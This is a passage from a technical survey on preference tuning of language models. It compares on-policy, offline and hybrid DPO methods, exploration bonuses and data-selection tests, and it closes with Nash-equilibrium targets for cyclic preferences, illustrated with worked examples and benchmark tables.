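Kim and colleagues tested on-policy DPO on TL;DR summaries with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and labels from a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. On-policy DPO kept improving over five rounds. Offline DPO, which made five passes over the first round's pairs, levelled off early and even declined after the first pass. The averages come from five runs, so the pattern is probably reliable, but the on-policy learner received five times as many labelled pairs.

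In the general chat experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a length-controlled win rate of 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Three epochs of offline DPO raised it to 41.3%, while on-policy DPO raised it to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after one, two and three rounds. Neither experiment tests the predicted rates, which would require varying the number of labels and recording how many each method needs to reach a given quality.

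An ordinary comparison gives only the winner, but a reward model can also give the difference in score. Kim and colleagues prove that learning from these differences makes the error fall as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$, down to a floor set by the reward model's mistakes. Their two methods based on this scored 44.0% and 44.1% on the chat benchmark, so the faster rate gave no visible gain over on-policy DPO.

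### When the good response almost never appears

Coverage improves only if the first batch contains some useful contrast. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves that online DPO may otherwise need a number of rounds exponential in $1/\beta$ when it explores passively, meaning that it labels whatever its current policy happens to write.

For example, suppose there are only two possible responses, A with a reward of 0 and B with a reward of 1, and the reference policy produces B with probability $e^{-1/(2\beta)}$. With $\beta = 0.05$, that is about once in 22,000 responses. The best policy multiplies B's probability relative to A's by $e^{1/\beta}$, or about 485 million, so it produces B 99.995% of the time.

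Passive online DPO samples two responses per round, so B takes about 11,000 rounds, on average, to appear. Until then, both responses in every pair are A, the DPO loss is 0.693 for every policy, and the gradient is zero. Halving $\beta$ to 0.025 squares the reference policy's odds against producing B. B then appears once in 485 million responses, and the average wait grows to about 240 million rounds.

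The exponential dependence comes from choosing the hardest reference policy for each $\beta$. With a smaller $\beta$, the best policy can favour a response that the reference policy writes more rarely. If the reference policy's probability of writing B stays fixed, lowering $\beta$ does not make B harder to find.

Xie and colleagues' formal bound is looser than this example. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, there is a reference policy with which online DPO can remain at least 0.125 below the best achievable objective for $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. That is six rounds at $\beta = 0.05$ and 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that an iterative method for preference games can fail in the same way.

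### Adding optimism to DPO

XPO, the method that Xie and colleagues propose, adds one term to the online DPO loss. In each round, the current policy writes one response and the reference policy writes the other, $\tilde y_i$. After labelling the pair, the learner minimises

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} L_{\mathrm{DPO}} \;+\; \alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i)$$

The new term is smallest when the policy gives low probability to the responses that the reference policy usually writes. In the example, $\tilde y_i$ is almost always A, so the term moves probability to B before anyone has judged B. The policy soon writes B, and a rater compares it with A. The DPO term then keeps probability on B if B usually wins, or pushes the policy back towards A if B usually loses.

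This is optimism, the opposite of the pessimism in χPO. An online learner can assume an untested response is good, because the next label will correct the assumption if it is wrong.

The number of comparisons in XPO's guarantee has no factor exponential in $1/\beta$. It grows with coverability, which is the coverage constant of the best possible data source for all the policies under consideration. In the example, a source that produced A and B equally often would have a coverage constant of 2, compared with about 22,000 for the reference policy.

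The guarantee is less reassuring for language models, because coverability can be as large as the number of possible responses if the policies being considered differ enough. The extra term also makes the loss non-convex, and nobody knows how to minimise it efficiently in general. Nor is the term enough to determine which responses should gain probability. With two responses, there is only one alternative to A, but a language model has many, and most of the strings that a reference policy rarely writes are worthless.

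Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three rounds of XPO. It scored 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 27.3% and 24.9 for the same procedure without the optimism term. They warn that a different random seed can change such results by three or four points, so the gain could be noise. A model from earlier work, trained on pairs made from the best and worst of eight responses instead of only two, scored 31.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 23.1 on Arena-Hard.

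### Saving labels without saving samples

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count labels and samples separately and show that a poor reference policy affects them differently. They also study linear softmax policies, but their $C$ is the single-policy coverage constant, a ratio of probabilities rather than of feature variances. The XPO paper had already shown that few labels can be enough even when coverage is poor, but Foster and colleagues prove that learning then requires many samples.

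Their hard case has one good response among a great many. A learner can try to guess the weights that would make this response likely, which takes exponentially many attempts when there are many features, or it can sample from the reference policy until the response appears. With enough features, any algorithm that labels only a small fraction of the possible responses must therefore draw on the order of $C$ or $e^{1/(2\beta)}$ samples, whichever is smaller. This bound doesn't apply to the two-response example, but only because that example has a single alternative to try.

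Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many pairs from the reference policy but requests a label only when the two responses differ in a way that earlier labelled pairs do not cover. In the example, it would discard the thousands of A–A pairs and start requesting labels when B appeared. It then fits a reward model, samples from a policy based on that model, labels those responses and repeats. The number of labels does not depend on the coverage constant.

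The number of samples does depend on $C$, both during training and afterwards. The final policy produces each answer by drawing from the reference policy and rejecting most of the draws, which takes on the order of $C$ samples. In the example, that would be tens of thousands per answer. Foster and colleagues also argue that methods like XPO, which change only the training loss, cannot match this guarantee in polynomial time.

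### Which pairs should the learner label?

The theories differ on where the two responses should come from. Kim and colleagues draw both from the current policy, and their proof relies on batches large enough to overcome the initial lack of coverage. Xie and colleagues draw one from the reference policy. They warn that drawing both from the current policy can stop XPO from exploring when $\beta$ is small, even if the reference policy has good coverage. Kim and colleagues also propose mixing fresh pairs with a specially designed set, which removes the dependence on coverage.

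*The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) analyses a simpler case, with a finite list of responses and rewards that differ by at most 1. It proves that when every response has equal weight in the update, the largest error in the reward gaps implied by the DPO policy falls to at most 0.214 after one update and then shrinks geometrically. The error shrinks more slowly for a passive learner when a good response is rare, because that response hardly ever enters the update.

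The number of labels needed also depends on what the developer wants to learn. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, studies learners that use the reward model that best fits the data so far, with no exploration bonus, and judges them only by whether that model ranks the right response first. By this standard, even an offline learner needs only on the order of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons for an expected loss of $\varepsilon$, and an online learner's total loss stays bounded however long it runs.

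Kang cites an offline requirement on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ comparisons for learning the whole randomised policy, where $\varepsilon$ is now the shortfall in the KL-regularised objective. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' $1/\varepsilon^2$, because that shortfall scales roughly with the square of the distance between the weights. Offline data therefore looks much less wasteful if the developer wants the best answer and doesn't care about the exact probabilities of the others.

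Kang assumes that the best response has a higher reward than every other response by some minimum margin. Near-paraphrases of the best response would violate this assumption. His rates also don't show the effect of coverage, which is contained in their constants. In the two-response example, an offline learner can tell that B is better than A only from pairs that contain B, which are about one pair in 11,000.

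### Which case is practical tuning in?

For summarisation and general chat, the starting model already seems to write the useful responses. In the first round of on-policy training, every response comes from the starting model, so any gain in that round comes from labelling responses it could already write. In Xie and colleagues' run without the optimism term, the first round raised the AlpacaEval score from 9.1% to 23.3%, and the next two rounds together added only four points. In Kim and colleagues' chat experiment, the first round accounted for 7.9 of the 13.5 points gained over three rounds.

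At typical values of $\beta$, between 0.01 and 0.1, the exponential bounds are alarmingly large, but they describe the worst-case reference policy. Foster and colleagues cite several studies in which existing pre-trained models had good coverage of the tasks the researchers cared about. This evidence is limited because a passive experiment cannot detect excellent responses that no policy sampled.

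Rarely sampled responses matter more for hard proofs and programs, the tasks for which Xie and colleagues intend deliberate exploration. A developer can roughly estimate how common good responses are by sampling many from the reference policy and having the intended judge score them. If one response in 50 is good, a batch of 1,000 pairs contains about 40 good ones, and labelling them can start the improvement. If one in a million is good, even the 256,000 pairs that Guo and colleagues needed for a visible change have only a 40% chance of containing one.

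## When is stored data enough, and what does mixing in new samples add?

Stored comparisons can be enough when they contain better responses than the model can write itself. A weak model may then learn more from them than from fresh samples, but as it improves, its own responses become more useful training data. Hybrid methods combine stored comparisons with fresh samples. Some use the fresh samples without labels to control how far the policy drifts, and others label them to add evidence about preferences.

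### When stored responses work better

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, compared stored and fresh pairs on five models. The stored pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts with responses from several language models. For the fresh pairs, the current policy wrote two responses to each prompt at the start of a round. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled both kinds, so differences between them did not come from using different labellers.

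Each model went through two rounds of DPO. Each round used either stored preference pairs or pairs the model generated itself, and every combination was tested. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in per cent.

| Training data | Llama-3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Stored | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
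| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Stored, then stored | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Stored, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| Own, then stored | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

Training on its own responses raised the win rate of Llama-3, which had already gone through preference tuning, by 9.5 points in the first round, three times as much as training on stored responses. Zephyr, which had gone through only supervised fine-tuning, gained 5.6 points from its own responses and 12.7 from stored ones. After a round of training on stored pairs, however, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own responses and only 3.0 from more stored data.

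The other three models did better with stored data than with their own in every comparison, but their results are weaker evidence. Their win rates stayed below 10%, and all but one of the gaps between stored and own data were under two points. Pythia got worse in its first round with either kind of data.

Zephyr's results fit the theory of coverage improvement, in which on-policy training works only if the first batches contain useful contrasts. A weak model's two responses are often both poor, so the model learns little about good responses from a label comparing them. UltraFeedback can supply good responses that the weak model would rarely write.

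### Variety first, quality later

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the model needs varied pairs to learn what the labeller prefers. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it needs high-quality responses.

To separate the effect of these properties from that of the responses' source, they also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3. These responses were better than the stored ones. After correcting for length, GPT-4 Turbo preferred a random Llama-3 response to the stored winner 58.8% of the time. But the two responses in each pair were more alike, as measured by their log-probabilities under the models in training.

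| Data for Zephyr | Gain in the first round | Gain after a round on stored pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Written by Llama-3 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Written by Zephyr | 5.6 | 12.5 |

In the first round, Llama-3's responses helped no more than Zephyr's own, so quality alone does not explain the success of the stored data. In the second round, Llama-3's responses helped nearly three times as much as the stored pairs, although models other than Zephyr had written both sets. Zephyr's own responses added four points more than Llama-3's, even though Llama-3 had the higher win rate at that point. Which model writes the responses therefore also seems to matter. This test used only one model, and the datasets may differ in other ways, such as style.

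### A test before training

Sun and colleagues also propose a test for choosing between new and stored data before each round. The policy writes two new responses to each of 2,000 prompts that have two stored responses, and the labeller compares each new response with each stored one. If the new responses win more than half of these comparisons, the developer trains on them. Otherwise, the developer trains on the stored pairs. The test takes about 3.2% as much compute as one epoch of DPO on the full dataset.

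The derivation compares how well two sources of text match the labeller's preferences. A source matches the labeller on a pair of responses when it gives the preferred response a higher probability than the other. Sun and colleagues assume that each source always gives its own responses a higher probability than the other source's. Under that assumption, the source that matches the labeller more often is the one whose responses the labeller prefers more often.

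Llama-3's own responses won 62% of the comparisons before any training. Zephyr's won 40% at first and 66% after a round of training on stored pairs, so the test indicated switching at that point, which was the right choice. Across five models with three starting points each, the test identified the better data in 14 of 15 cases, though some of those choices made little difference.

The test failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. Zephyr's responses won 58% of the comparisons, but another round of training on them raised the win rate by only 5.5 points, compared with 8.5 for stored pairs. Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to the quality of Zephyr's responses, which won only 46% of comparisons under the length-corrected measure. The test could therefore give the opposite recommendation for the same model if the developer had better stored responses or used a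 different labeller.

SLiC-HF, another loss for training directly on pairs, showed a similar pattern but had one serious failure. After a round on stored pairs, Llama-3 had a win rate of 28.9%, and its own responses won 66% of the test comparisons. Training on those responses cut the win rate to 12.7%. DPO did not collapse in this way, so choosing data well does not guarantee stable training with every loss. Sun and colleagues suggest that blending the data gradually might work better than switching suddenly, but they leave this to future work.

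### When a weaker model writes the pairs

*CroCo* is evidence for using a model's own responses. EuroLLM-9B generated 64 responses to each of 20,000 prompts in seven European languages, and a reward model trained on English preferences scored them. The highest-scoring response became the winner. The loser was the response whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average, because earlier work had found this more useful than the lowest-scoring one. *CroCo* then repeated the procedure with responses from aya-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, and trained EuroLLM-9B on those.

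When EuroLLM was trained on all seven languages, its own responses worked better than another model's in five of them, by 0.6 or 0.7 points on a set of language benchmarks. The other model's responses worked better in Danish and Italian, by 0.6 and 1.2 points. The gap was larger when EuroLLM was trained on Italian alone. Its own responses raised its score by 3.6 points, while the other model's lowered it by 0.5.

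*CroCo* concludes that the gap comes from the source of the responses, not their quality. The experiment does not separate the two, because aya-3B is weaker than EuroLLM-9B, scoring lower in all seven languages. The experiment also does not contradict Zephyr's results, since Zephyr began with stored responses that were usually better than its own. A developer choosing between datasets needs to know both where the stored responses came from and how good they are compared with the policy's.

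Weak responses can still be useful as the rejected response in a preference pair. *CroCo* cites Geng and colleagues (2025), who found that the quality gap within each pair drives improvement. A pair can show the direction of improvement even if neither response is as good as the policy's best.

### Tuning on the preferred responses first

Developers can also narrow the mismatch by changing the model instead of the data. They first fine-tune it to imitate the preferred responses in the stored comparisons, then use the result as both the starting policy and the reference policy for DPO. Rafailov and colleagues recommend this when the model that generated the stored responses is unavailable.

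Suppose the original reference policy writes a stored winner 1% of the time, and this response has a reward one point higher than any other. With $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy writes it only 6.9% of the time, because the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference. If supervised tuning raises the starting probability to 60%, the best policy writes it 92% of the time. The reward and $\beta$ are the same, but the KL penalty now measures distance from the tuned policy.

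The tuned policy also writes more text like the stored responses, so the comparisons are more relevant to its current behavior. This would help explain why offline DPO produced more safe answers in Xu and colleagues' experiments after supervised tuning on the dataset's safe responses. But this tuning does not remove the need for fresh samples. Tang and colleagues tuned their policy on both the preferred and rejected responses before preference training, and online training still did better.

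Imitation can also make a model's responses worse, so preferred responses are a good target only if they improve on what the model already writes. In *CroCo*, supervised tuning of EuroLLM-9B on translated responses from an instruction dataset lowered its average score by as much as 9.9 points in one language. Tuning on its own highest-scoring responses lowered the score less, and DPO on pairs of its own responses never lowered it by more than 1.3 points.

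### Adding samples without labels

HyPO, the method that Song and colleagues propose for controlling reverse KL, suits developers who want to keep using stored comparisons but can also sample from the policy. It minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{HyPO}} = L_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term uses stored pairs, and the second uses fresh samples. The coefficient $\lambda$ is separate from $\beta$ and needs tuning, because there is no reward model whose score range would limit the drift.

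The fresh samples are responses to prompts from the stored dataset. For each one, the algorithm looks up the log ratio between the policy's probability and the reference policy's, and uses it to estimate the gradient of the penalty:

$$\nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\; \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

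The algorithm treats the log ratio as a fixed number when computing this gradient. It then updates the policy with both terms at once.

In the earlier IPO example, one policy put 97% of its probability on the unjudged response. The penalty, which doesn't require anyone to judge the responses, would lower that response's probability because its log ratio is 1.07. It would raise the probabilities of the other two responses, which have log ratios of −2.8 and −3.5, whenever the policy generated them.

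Song and colleagues compared HyPO with DPO on TL;DR summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows averages over three training runs.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO raised the win rate and lowered the reverse KL at both sizes. The six-point gain for the larger model is well outside the variation between runs, but the four-point gain for the smaller one is less certain. When training continued for five epochs, HyPO drifted less from the reference policy than DPO did.

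The gains were smaller in general chat, where the researchers trained only the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it nearly unchanged at 8.09. HyPO's penalty therefore seems to have prevented a decline on that benchmark without improving on the original model.

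HyPO needs no reward model and no value network, the extra network that PPO trains to predict future reward. But it must generate text during training, which is one of the main burdens that offline DPO avoids. Song and colleagues acknowledge that its win rate on summaries is still lower than PPO's. This is consistent with the evidence that a reward model helps partly by scoring new wordings, since HyPO does not score the samples it generates.

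### Adding new labels to the old ones

A developer who can pay for new judgements can train on old and new pairs together. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) analyses one such method, HPO, which extends XPO, the online method that adds optimism to DPO. HyPO also stands for "hybrid preference optimization" but is a different method.

In each round, the current policy writes one response and a second policy, built from earlier ones, writes another. A person or model labels the pair. The learner then draws $m$ pairs from the stored dataset and minimises the DPO loss on these and all pairs labelled so far, plus XPO's optimism term. With $m = 0$, the method is XPO.

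After $T$ new labels, the best of the policies trained so far falls short of the optimal value by at most

$$K \sqrt{\frac{(1 + m/T)\, S}{T}}$$

where $K$ collects logarithms and factors that depend on the range of rewards. $S$ measures how much the learner still has to explore, meaning how often it can meet responses whose relative value its past data do not determine. Stored pairs can only lower $S$, but using more of them raises the factor $1 + m/T$. If the learner draws as many stored pairs as it buys new labels, this factor doubles, so $S$ has to fall by more than half before the bound improves.

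The guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the policy class contains the optimal policy, and that every policy's implied rewards stay within a bounded range. It doesn't require the stored dataset to have any minimum coverage, so responses from a poor policy can still help. However, as with XPO, the loss is hard to minimise.

Bose and colleagues make a stronger claim for rewards that are linear in $d$ known features. Let $d_{\mathrm{hyb}}$ be the number of feature directions that the stored pairs barely cover. They state that the hybrid learner's error is on the order of $\sqrt{d\, d_{\mathrm{hyb}}/T}$, ignoring logarithms and the range of rewards, while purely online or offline learning with $T$ labels can do no better than $\sqrt{d^2/T}$ in the worst case. If there are 100 features and the stored pairs barely cover 10 directions, the hybrid learner would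 need a tenth as many new labels for the same error.

This cannot be right in general. An online learner could collect its first $T$ labels on pairs that cover every direction, then treat those pairs as stored data and run HPO for another $T$. With enough features, its error would fall below the minimum that Bose and colleagues also prove for an online learner with $2T$ labels. The weak step in the proof drops the directions that the stored data cover well. Each of these still adds a term of $\log(1 + 4T/(m\lambda))$, where $\lambda$ measures how much the stored pairs vary in that direction. With 100 features and $m = T$, these terms average at least 4.6, which is too large to ignore.

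By the same reasoning, if an online learner could have sampled from the same source, 10,000 stored pairs can replace at most about 10,000 new labels in the worst case. That is still a large saving when the pairs already exist and new labels are expensive.

Bose and colleagues tested HPO only in a simulation, with 500 possible responses and 100 features. HPO started with 500 stored pairs from the reference policy, too few for offline methods to find a good policy. It outperformed offline and purely online methods that used the same total number of labels. The online methods were practical algorithms that may not have made the best use of their labels, so the result is compatible with the worst-case limit. The simulation does not show how large the benefit would be for a language model.

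### Alternating between old data and new labels

Xiong and colleagues (2024) had earlier proposed an iterative scheme that first trains on stored preferences, then repeatedly samples new responses, gets labels for them and updates the policy. Song and colleagues point out that, unlike HyPO, this scheme needs an additional reward model to label the new responses.

Bose and colleagues object that the theory for this scheme assumes the stored data cover the optimal policy and does not calculate how much hybrid training saves. Kim and colleagues raise a different problem with GSHF, a theoretical version of the scheme. Its batches need only about $d/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, but the number of rounds grows at least in proportion to the number of features, and the learner has to recompute its exploration policy after each round. Frequent rounds are especially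 inconvenient when people supply the labels, because training has to wait for them.

### Designing the stored half

Kim and colleagues reduce the number of rounds to two by choosing in advance which responses to compare. In each round, half the samples come from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution called a preferential optimal design. The developer can calculate this distribution and generate its responses before training begins.

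The design comes from the theory of experiments. Suppose that length is the only feature that affects preferences, and that response length is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If a reference policy's responses are spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.55, comparing them reveals very little about the value of length because they are nearly the same. The best design samples the shortest possible response half the time and the longest half the time, even if neither is a good response. Its variance in length is 0.25, compared with about 0.0008 for the reference policy. If preferences are not too one-sided, one comparison between its responses is on average as informative as about 300 comparisons between the reference policy's responses.

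With many features, the algorithm first finds a design for each prompt that makes the least certain prediction as precise as possible. It then calculates how often to use each prompt. In the first round, the designed pairs give a rough estimate in every feature direction, which is enough to produce a policy with good coverage of the target policy. Responses from that first policy then make the second estimate precise where it matters for the target policy.

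Kim and colleagues prove that reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons per round, ignoring logarithms, where $R$ is an upper bound on the size of the feature weights. This count doesn't depend on how well the reference policy covers the target. The proof assumes the same linear softmax policies and Bradley-Terry preferences as their analysis of on-policy DPO. It also assumes that $\beta$ is roughly $1/R$ and $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$.

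The method is far from practical for language models because it requires a design over all possible responses to every prompt. It also requires known, fixed features, whereas a network's internal features change during training. Still, it suggests that a stored set can complement fresh samples better if it contains informative contrasts that the policy would rarely produce.

### What training recipes store and what they sample

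Published recipes often train on stored data first and the model's own samples second. Sun and colleagues note that some developers start with on-policy pairs while others warm up on stored pairs first, and that there are no clear guidelines for choosing. The recipes below also differ in what they store, which isn't always responses.

| Work | Stored material | Responses from the model being trained | Labeller |
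|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Pairs from several models | 2 per prompt and round | PairRM, 0.4 billion parameters |
| *CroCo* | 20,000 prompts per language | 64 per prompt | Reward model, 8 billion parameters |
| OffSeeker | 33,000 demonstrations | Several per task, giving 21,000 pairs | Large language model |
| rDPO | 300,000 instructions with scoring criteria | Several per instruction | Judge with 30 billion parameters, run three times |

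*OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model of the same name to research questions by searching the web. The model first learned to imitate complete research sessions by proprietary models. It then made several attempts at each task, and a stronger model scored them. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst produced up to four preference pairs per task for DPO. The researchers call this offline training because the model generates attempts in only one round, although the preference pairs come from its own attempts.

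DPO improved the imitation-trained model on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. The final model beat WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning, on three benchmarks and lost to it on the other three. The two agents also learned from different tasks and demonstrations, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of offline versus online training.

Zhou and colleagues also ran online training with GRPO to measure its cost. Fifty updates cost about \$350 in web search fees and took roughly 17 to 25 hours, at 20 to 30 minutes per update. They estimate that WebExplorer's online training cost more than \$2,918 in search fees. They list these fees as zero for offline training, but that figure covers only the training itself. Producing the demonstrations and the model's attempts also required web searches, though the developer pays for these once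 and can reuse the results.

Offline training is cheap, but it may miss large gains. In results that Zhou and colleagues collected from other work, online reinforcement learning raised a 30-billion-parameter WebSailor model's score from 28.3 to 44.1 on a benchmark of difficult web searches in Chinese. On the same benchmark, the score of a smaller agent, DeepDive-9B, fell from 15.7 to 15.1. Whether online training is worth its cost can therefore depend on the model.

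Sampling new responses doesn't help if the labels are poor. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) took a model that answers questions about images and trained it on its own responses, labelled in two ways. When they chose pairs by the outcome of each response, the model's average score on three benchmarks fell from 81.1 to 75.8. It rose to 82.7 when they instead scored responses against a checklist written for each question. They argue that coarse labels miss differences in reasoning, completeness and use of the image.

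rDPO stores the questions and checklists instead of the responses. These do not go out of date when the policy changes, so a developer can reuse them for another model or a later round. The developer still has to sample and judge responses each time. The judge scores every response three times and takes the median for each checklist item, which reduces errors but triples the number of judgements.

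The number of samples per prompt matters just as much. Sun and colleagues generated about 120,000 responses per round for roughly 61,000 training prompts. *CroCo*'s recipe produced 1.28 million per language, or nearly nine million for seven languages. The reward model scored all 64 responses in each group, but at most two were used in a preference pair. Drawing fewer samples would reduce the scoring proportionally, but would also make each group less likely to contain an unusually good response.

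## What does a Nash equilibrium aim for that a single reward misses?

A reward model ranks all the responses to a prompt from best to worst. Pairwise preferences don't always fit a single ranking, because A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can still beat A. For such a cycle, a Nash equilibrium is a mix of the responses that no other policy beats more than half the time. When the Bradley-Terry model holds and there is no KL penalty, both approaches pick the same response, so the equilibrium is no better as a target.

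### How cycles arise

Suppose three equally large groups of parents compare three explanations of why the sky is blue. One group ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two thirds of the parents prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each parent's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, which is known as the Condorcet paradox. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if there are no ties, a score can rank the majority's choice higher in every pair only when there are no such cycles.

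A single judge can also produce a cycle by applying different standards to different pairs. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built a test set this way, ranking some pairs by honesty and others by helpfulness.

The rest of this section uses a stronger cycle, in which A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 70%, and C beats A 60%. Pooling the choices of people who each rank A, B, and C consistently could not produce these numbers. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three results, so the pooled percentages could add up to at most 200%, but these add up to 220%. A judge asked about all three pairs would have to pick A over B, B over C, and C over A at least 20% of the time.

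### What a fitted score does with a cycle

If the dataset has the same number of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are 0.55 for A, 0 for C and −0.14 for B. These scores predict the wrong winner for two of the three pairs.

| Comparison | Actual win rate | Rate implied by the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 90% | 67% |
| B against C | 70% | 47% |
| C against A | 60% | 37% |

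A comes first because its average win rate against the other two is 65%, compared with 45% for C and 40% for B. A policy that maximises this score always writes A, even though C wins 60% of its comparisons with A.

The winner also depends on which pairs the developer collected. If comparisons between A and C are missing, the fitted score still puts A first. If those between A and B are missing, it puts B first, and if those between B and C are missing, it puts C first. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) gives a similar example. A preference model avoids this problem in principle because it takes both responses as input and estimates each win rate separately, but it still needs enough data to estimate them well.

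### The preference game

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed using these win rates directly. Two players each choose a policy, and each player's payoff is the chance that its response wins:

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi'}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

The minimax winner is the policy with the best result against its toughest opponent:

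$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Any policy wins half the time against a copy of itself, so no policy can guarantee a win rate above 50%. The minimax winner wins at least half the time against any opponent. When both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

In the example, the minimax winner writes A, B and C with probabilities 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7. C has the largest share because only B beats it, and B is a risky choice when A beats it so heavily. Each response wins exactly half the time against this mixture:

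$$\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}\quad & \tfrac{2}{7}(0.5) + \tfrac{1}{7}(0.9) + \tfrac{4}{7}(0.4) = 0.5 \\
\text{B:}\quad & \tfrac{2}{7}(0.1) + \tfrac{1}{7}(0.5) + \tfrac{4}{7}(0.7) = 0.5 \\
\text{C:}\quad & \tfrac{2}{7}(0.6) + \tfrac{1}{7}(0.3) + \tfrac{4}{7}(0.5) = 0.5
\end{aligned}$$

Any other policy is a mixture of these responses, so it also wins half the time.

The duality gap measures how far a policy is from equilibrium:

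$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} P(\pi' \succ \pi) - \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi') = 2\max_{\pi'} P(\pi' \succ \pi) - 1$$

Always writing A has a gap of 0.2, because C beats it 60% of the time. The gap is 0.4 for always writing C and 0.8 for always writing B. Writing each a third of the time also has a gap of 0.2, since A beats that mixture 60% of the time. Only the equilibrium has a gap of zero. Finding it requires a suitable algorithm, because repeated preference training on a cycle can keep oscillating. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves this for a variant of IPO.

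### When both targets pick the same response

Suppose instead that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, with scores of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. A then beats B 73% of the time and C 88% of the time. Any policy that sometimes writes B or C loses to one that always writes A, so the only equilibrium is to always write A, which also maximises the reward. Liu and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of responses, provided there are no ties.

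If self-play still produces a better model on such preferences, the gain must come from something other than the target. Self-play may have used fresher samples or more labels, or its preference model may have been more accurate on new responses than the reward model was.

The equilibrium also consists of a single response whenever that response, known in voting theory as a Condorcet winner, beats every other one, even if the others form a cycle among themselves. A fitted score can rank another response above the Condorcet winner even when there is no cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two people rank three responses X, Y, Z, and three people rank them Z, X, Y. Z beats each of the others by three votes to two, so the equilibrium is Z. X gets the higher fitted score because its average win rate is 70%, against 60% for Z. It isn't obvious that Z is the better choice, since two of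 the five people rank it last and nobody ranks X last.

### How the KL penalty changes both targets

In practice, both methods penalise drift from the reference policy. The penalised game is

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} \; P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Munos and colleagues prove that it has exactly one equilibrium. At that point, the policy is the best reply to itself, so it satisfies

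$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{P(y \succ \pi^* \mid x)}{\beta}\right)$$

This has the same form as the RLHF solution, except that a response's win rate against the equilibrium replaces its reward. The table compares the two targets for the cycle when the reference policy produces A, B and C equally often.

| β | Reward target: A, B, C | Equilibrium: A, B, C |
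|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63%, 16%, 21% | 39%, 28%, 33% |
| 0.1 | 99.5%, 0.1%, 0.4% | 43%, 15%, 42% |
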